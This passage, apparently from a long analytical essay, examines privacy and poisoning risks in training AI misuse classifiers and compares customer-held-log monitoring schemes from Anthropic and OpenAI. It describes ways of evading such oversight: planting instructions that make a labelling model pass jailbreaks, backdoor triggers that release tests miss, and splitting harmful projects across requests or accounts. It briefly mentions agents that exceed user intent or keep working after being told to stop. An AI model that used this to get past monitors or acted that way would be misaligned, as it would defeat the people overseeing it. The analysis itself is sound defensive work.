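Even a simple count at ε = 1 doesn't reliably reveal whether one unit is present, but it clearly reveals 200. Protecting single messages therefore lets a classifier learn the most. But it protects people the least, because a patient who sends 50 messages about one illness has a combined multiplier of e^50. According to Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, DP-SGD naturally limits the effect of each example, whereas protecting users requires limiting each user's total effect. Urania protects single conversations, so its protection also weakens for anyone who has several.

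Business customers may want the strictest version, which protects whole organisations. A bank's planned merger could appear in the conversations of 500 employees, and protecting each account separately would not hide it. But with organisation-wide protection, an attack on a single bank disappears from the training data however often it happens.

Differential privacy seems better suited to the harmless examples in a training set than to the harmful ones. Ordinary requests are plentiful and share many features, such as their length, their format and the way coding agents phrase things. Privacy law also makes them the hardest examples to collect. Combining a differentially private copy of ordinary traffic with attacks from bounties and confirmed cases would avoid the worst of the conflict with privacy law.

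Annamalai and colleagues note that the noise often harms outliers and under-represented groups most, so harmless users with unusual requests would still be at a disadvantage. If only a few toxicologists use a model, their requests may be missing from the private copy, and the classifier will keep flagging them.

### Does deleting the logs remove what the classifier learned?

A classifier keeps what it learned after the provider deletes the training text, and how much of that text it could still reveal depends on its design. A linear probe has too few parameters to store many conversations. Larger classifiers can memorise whole examples, as OpenAI's early moderation classifier seems to have done.

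Anthropic's first output classifiers also learned to predict the next word of each answer, which is how language models memorise text. If a provider trained a classifier this way on real conversations, someone who stole it might be able to make it reproduce parts of those conversations.

An attacker may not need the text at all. In membership inference, someone who already has a message tries to work out whether it was in the training data, for example by checking whether the classifier is unusually confident about it. For most models that would reveal little of interest. For a misuse classifier, it could reveal that the provider had filed a named person's message under attempted extortion. Differential privacy limits this directly. For any such test,

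true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test for whose data the provider used can correctly identify at most 2.7% of those people if it wrongly identifies 1% of everyone else. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a whole language model trained with this kind of noise to prevent memorisation, and reports that the noise makes training less stable.

Without such a guarantee, the surest way to remove a conversation's influence is to retrain the classifier without it. That would be very expensive for a main model, but misuse classifiers are smaller and providers replace them often. When a user exercises a right to erasure, the provider can leave the conversation out of the next version. To save work, it could split the data into 20 parts, train a small classifier on each and combine their scores. Deleting a conversation would then require retraining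 only one of the 20. With 200 confirmed cases of a rare harm, though, each classifier would see only about ten. Other unlearning methods adjust the finished classifier instead of retraining it, but proving that they have removed all of a conversation's influence is harder.

Text derived from a conversation is easier to overlook than the conversation itself. If a provider deletes a reported attack but keeps the variations that rapid response made from it, some may still include the name of the victim's employer or the layout of their network. To prevent this, the provider would have to record which examples came from each conversation and delete them along with it. Private synthetic text avoids this problem because, by design, no single person's data has much influence on it.

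### Training data that attackers plant

An attacker can write to a provider's logs just by using the model. People who read the training data may notice odd examples. When nobody reads it, a model usually assigns the labels, and the attacker can include instructions to that model in the traffic. Annamalai and colleagues' planted instructions got through one model and changed what the next one wrote. An attacker could use similar text to make a labelling model mark a jailbreak as harmless, and the next classifier would learn to let it through.

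How much an attacker has to plant depends on how the provider selects its training data. Corrupting 1% of the data was enough for the attacks on rapid response described earlier. If the provider trains on a random sample of all traffic, the attacker needs about 10,000 requests in every million to reach 1%. If it trains on flagged traffic, and its classifier flags 1,400 requests per million, about 14 are enough. Active learning makes labelling much more efficient, but it also makes planting easier. The timing that protects Anthropic's research studies would not protect a classifier retrained every week, since an attacker could plant text at any time.

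Federated learning gives an attacker even more control, because a dishonest participant can send any change to the classifier without writing a conversation. Secure aggregation then hides that change from the server, along with everyone else's.

Differential privacy limits a single poisoner's influence for the same reason that it hides a single attacker's jailbreak, but the limit weakens as the poisoner controls more accounts. At ε = 1, ten accounts have a combined multiplier of about 22,000, which is no limit in practice. At ε = 0.1 their multiplier is only 2.7, but the classifier would also learn much less from everyone else. Applying the privacy guarantee to each organisation rather than each account helps if organisations have to sign a contract, since a fake company is harder to set up than a free account.

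Testing each new classifier on confirmed examples before release should catch a general loss of accuracy. It is unlikely to catch a backdoor triggered only by one unusual phrase, because the provider doesn't know which phrase to test.

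## Can misuse spread over many requests be caught without the provider holding the logs?

Differential privacy can hide an attack that affects only one customer. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a different approach. Software reads all of one customer's stored traffic, the customer holds the logs or the keys to them, and the provider's staff see no text. Such software could find attacks that no single request reveals, although neither company has published how many it catches. Under the current terms, this approach gives the provider very little data to train a classifier on.

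### What a single request doesn't show

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a company's stolen access key look ordinary one at a time. In repeated probing, someone keeps sending versions of a request that the safeguards block. In a split project, someone divides a harmful task into questions that are each reasonable on their own.

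Real campaigns can combine these. Pogorelec cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. One AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, so no single conversation contained the whole attack.

A provider can catch some misuse spread over many requests, such as repeated probing, by counting each account's classifier flags, without storing the text of the requests. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with older zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. If someone sends 300 versions of a forbidden request and the classifier flags 95% of them, the account will have 285 flags. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ordinary user who sends 300 requests will have 0.3 flags on average. A toxicologist might have dozens, but the count still distinguishes most users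 from the attacker.

A provider may also be able to detect a stolen API key from the timing and volume of requests, which it can record without keeping conversations. A harmful project split across many requests is much harder to detect this way, because each request can go unflagged and the requests are linked by their subject matter. Split projects are therefore the main argument for storing text.

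### Adding up weak evidence

A detector that remembers earlier requests can keep a running score for each account. For every request x_i, it compares how likely such a request would be in a harmful project and in ordinary work, and adds the logarithm of that ratio:

S = Σ log [ p(x_i | harmful) / p(x_i | harmless) ]

Suppose some mild warning sign, such as a question about what security tools can detect, appears in 20% of the requests in a harmful project and 5% of those in ordinary work. A request with the sign multiplies the odds of harm by 4 (0.20/0.05), and a request without it multiplies them by 0.84 (0.80/0.95). If one account in 10,000 is pursuing a harmful project, a typical harmful account would look like this:

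| Requests on record | Warning signs | Odds multiplied by | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 50 | 10 | about 1,100 | 10% |
| 100 | 20 | about 1.2 million | 99% |

The first row gives a provider too little evidence to act on, but the last row is close to proof, even though the account's behaviour has become no more suspicious. Tracking signs across requests can also help clear an ordinary account. If it shows one sign in 20 requests, its odds of misuse fall to about 0.15 times their starting value. OpenAI likewise argues that broader context helps to tell legitimate activity from misuse.

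Real traffic is harder to classify than this example, which assumes known rates and independent requests. Penetration testers ask about security tools all day, so their scores would climb as fast as an attacker's, and a longer record would only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong classification. Unlike attackers, they have a contract with the company they are testing. The customer's own staff can look that up, but the provider usually can't.

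The detector also has to identify which requests belong together. If the same 100 requests were spread across ten accounts, each account's record would raise the odds only about fourfold. Both companies say they look for patterns across accounts. But each customer's logs now sit in separate storage, and it is unclear whether either company's software can connect accounts at different businesses.

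Measurements on real traffic are scarce. Alfano and colleagues tested their cyber-misuse probe on single sessions, not on campaigns that span several. Clio succeeded against a network of spam accounts, but it may miss a slow campaign inside one bank's traffic, which probably wouldn't form a large group of similar conversations.

### One request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Take a bank that has set up Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and uses Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own interface. One of its coding agents sends a request, and then, according to Anthropic and Pogorelec:

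1. Anthropic's real-time classifiers score the request and the answer, as they do for other customers.
2. A record of the exchange goes to the bank's own cloud storage, under the bank's encryption key. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
3. Automated systems scan a rolling window of the bank's traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, for stolen or leaked credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.
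4. If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The bank can collect it from its storage or feed it into the security software it already uses.
5. The bank's staff investigate, using the conversations in their own logs.

On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment, so Anthropic has less direct access to evidence of misuse.

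Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer could hold its own logs and still let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations. Under the full arrangement, which Anthropic calls EFS ZDR, customers can't submit new batch jobs, though an older ZDR agreement allows them, and can't use Anthropic's hosted agent service. With the most capable models, a customer-managed key also disables structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed format.

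Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't stated how far back the software looks, and that the company argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without showing that this has to be 30 days. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says customers will have to keep the same 30 days. The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. These accounts may be compatible if customers can keep logs for longer than the software scans them. In the example above, having 100 requests on record instead of 50 raised a 10% suspicion to near certainty, so a short window could make the detector much weaker against slow campaigns.

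Anthropic's documentation also doesn't make clear whether the two-year exception for flagged content applies under EFS. If it does, Anthropic would still hold some of the bank's most sensitive conversations. Otherwise, it would not keep records of even the attacks its classifiers caught.

### One request under Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's design also starts with automated checks on each exchange. The text then stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that the customer holds and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both versions, automated systems read related exchanges together to look for repeated probing, coordination between accounts, threats disguised as research, and agents that keep working after being told to stop.

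When the systems detect possible misuse, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only its category and severity, such as "cyberattack, high", which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can check the alert against its own records, appeal, and choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
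|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who runs the monitoring | Anthropic or the cloud provider | OpenAI |
| What the customer receives | Safety Cases | Full alerts |
| What the provider's staff receive | No conversation text, and no stated copy of the alert | Category and severity |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
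| State of the rollout | Public beta since November 2026 | Tests with early customers in August 2026, later progress unclear |

The important difference, shown in the fourth row, is that OpenAI learns that a customer has a problem even if the customer doesn't report it. Anthropic describes flags that go "directly to the customer", and it is unclear whether its own systems keep a count of them.

### What neither company has published

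EFS is further along than OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the public beta on November 24, less than three months after the announcement. Eligible organisations receive instructions for joining. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that OpenAI planned to start its rollout in September and publish a white paper at the same time. By early December, no such paper was easy to find.

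The technical white paper in Anthropic's online Trust Center covers the June policy, under which Anthropic holds the logs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the company gave few technical details of EFS when it announced the system, and that neither company had disclosed its criteria for what is unsafe or counts as a cyberattack.

The most important missing figures are how much misuse the software catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Without the false alarm rate, a customer can't plan its staffing. Suppose a company has 20,000 accounts and attackers are misusing two of them. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless accounts each month, the security team gets about 20 false alarms and at most two real ones. At 1%, it gets about 200 false alarms. Each alert may concern dozens of conversations over several weeks, so it takes much longer to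 check than a single blocked prompt.

### Who does the investigating

Many large customers wanted this work. Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, said of EFS: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks helped define who holds the data and keys, what data automated review can access, and when a person may look at it. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, said that balancing control of data with model safety is critical to adoption in security-sensitive organisations.

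This is still weak evidence about customers in general. Anthropic picked the endorsements, and Help Net Security describes the companies it consulted as a self-selected group of large buyers. A bank already has a team that watches for insider threats around the clock, but a 40-person law firm may have the same duty of confidentiality and nobody to read the alerts.

Analysts raised the same problem with OpenAI's design. *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, cites Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation rather than removing it. In Gogia's account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. That comparison was fair in August, but a week later Anthropic announced EFS, which also leaves the case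 with the customer and may leave Anthropic without the alert.

Gogia also warned that Private Safety Processing isn't a forensic record. A company that needs to prove what an intruder did has to keep its own evidence for longer than monitoring requires. Apeksha Kaushik of Gartner was more positive, suggesting that such designs could help banks and hospitals adopt AI, depending on the details and on what regulators accept.

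Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing the logs and for each time software reads them or moves them out. The customer being monitored also pays for the investigators.

### What comes back for training

Neither design routinely gives the provider the labelled text that a classifier learns from. Under EFS, the terms forbid training on the logs, and the verdicts belong to the customer's staff. OpenAI trains on business data only if the customer opts in. Monitoring software assigns the category and severity, so they aren't a verdict from a person who checked the case, and without the text they aren't a training example.

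Suppose the software raises 1,000 alerts in a month, and customers' staff confirm 300 as attacks and clear the other 700. OpenAI would know the total number of alerts and how many fell into each category. If customers appealed 100 of the mistaken alerts and shared the conversations, OpenAI would also have 100 texts, nearly all harmless. Training on those texts, if permitted, would mainly teach the classifier what to stop flagging. OpenAI would not see the 300 confirmed attacks unless some customers asked for help.

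| What could come back | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing | What a classifier team could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Go to the customer | Category and severity go to OpenAI | Notice a surge and make synthetic examples of that kind of harm |
| Verdicts | Stay with the customer's staff | Only through appeals or reports | Estimate precision, adjust thresholds |
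| Appealed conversations | No routine described | If the customer chooses | Reduce false alarms |
| Confirmed attacks | If the customer chooses | If the customer chooses | Start rapid response |
| Attacks the monitoring missed | Nothing | Nothing | – |

Collecting only verdicts from customers would be an easy improvement. If customers returned one word for each of the 1,000 alerts, "confirmed" or "cleared", the provider would know that precision was 30%, give or take about three points. A breakdown by category would show which detectors wasted most of the reviewers' time. No conversation would have to leave the customer's storage. Neither company has described such a routine, though, and customers may feel that confirming an alert amounts to reporting themselves.

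Monitoring across requests also produces the examples that real-time classifiers most need. Once a campaign is discovered, the harmless-looking requests at its start can be recognized as part of an attack, and a classifier could learn from them how such attacks begin. Under 30-day retention, Anthropic could at least study such cases to improve its safeguards, even though its right to train on them is unclear. Under EFS, the software can connect the requests, but what it finds can't be used to improve the next classifier.

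Even if a provider had permission to train on such cases, labelling every request from a campaign as harmful would be risky. Ordinary engineers send most of the same requests every day, so a single-request classifier trained on those labels would flag the engineers' requests too. It would be better to use the cases to train the detector that reads whole sequences.

Customer-held logs restore the ability, lost under ZDR, to search past traffic for a newly discovered jailbreak. When a provider learns of one, it can use the report to improve its detector, then run the new version over the logs still stored to find out who used the method before the fix. The results go to the affected customers, so several could learn in the same week that they had been attacked in the same way, and the provider's classifier team would not know unless one of them told it.

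### When the customer is the abuser

Alerting the customer works well if an outsider has stolen its key, because its staff can immediately check whether an employee sent the requests.

If the customer itself is behind the misuse, EFS sends the alert to the abuser, who also controls the storage, the encryption key and the people who review the flags. Anthropic hasn't explained what happens if a customer ignores its Safety Cases or cuts off the software's access to the logs. An obvious safeguard would be to refuse further requests when the software can't read the logs, since a loss of access can be detected without seeing any text.

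Two things reduce the danger. Organisations have to be eligible, which keeps out most anonymous customers, and Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic under the temporary ZDR arrangement that precedes EFS. But real-time classifiers miss projects split over many requests, so Anthropic would find it hard to detect a company that passed the eligibility check and later misused the model this way.

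OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI receives the category and severity whether or not the customer wants it to. But OpenAI has to act on a label it can't check. If it suspends a hospital over a false alarm, the hospital has to choose between losing access and showing OpenAI the patient records that caused the alert. A cautious provider would wait for several severe signals before acting, which would give a real abuser more time.

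Software companies that build on Claude fall somewhere between the victim and the abuser, because an attacker may be one of their own customers. Examples include Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, and the legal and financial AI companies that endorsed EFS. If a customer is the attacker, the software company receives an alert about someone who pays it, and it often knows less about that person's work than a bank knows about its staff's. Anthropic says it is working to support third-party products of this kind but hasn't described who would answer the alerts.

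### Who can check the claims

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* calls "our employees can't see it" a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". Software that scans conversations has to decrypt and read them, wherever they are stored. Gogia argues that a system also can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something about the past. Gogia considers the design feasible and sees verifying it as the difficulty.

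Customers who manage their own encryption keys can partly check how those keys are used. Anthropic says that with its general feature for customer-managed keys, the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. If EFS works the same way, a bank could see that the software had used its key 5,000 times on Tuesday, and could investigate if the number suddenly doubled. The bank couldn't tell from the log what the software did with the text after decrypting it, or whether a Safety Case contained more than it should.

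Remote attestation can close part of that gap. The processor measures the program it is about to run and signs the result, and the customer releases its key only if the measurement matches a version that someone trustworthy has inspected. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such methods give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, but lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved difficulties.

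Updates are a particular problem for misuse detection because each version of a detector has a new measurement that inspectors have to approve, and a provider that retrains its detector every week produces 52 versions a year. Publishing the detector's code, as Google does for its system that counts topics in Recorder transcripts, would let anyone inspect it but would also show attackers what it detects. One solution is to keep the detector secret and publish only the program around it, which controls what information can leave. Inspectors would then approve that program once and could ignore most retraining, provided the alert format is too narrow to carry any text. An alert made up of a category and a severity easily meets that condition, but a detailed alert written by a language model might not.

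These checks test whether the data stays private. Customers could separately test whether the monitoring catches misuse, using the planted attacks described earlier. With Anthropic's permission, a bank's red team could run a harmless imitation of a campaign over two weeks and see whether a Safety Case arrived. One bank would learn little from a single success, but 50 banks running the same few campaigns could produce a usable detection rate.

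Outside evaluators could do it more systematically. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) began evaluating the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring in November 2026. Private Safety Processing would be a suitable system for them to evaluate. When the DeepLearning.AI article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the provider.
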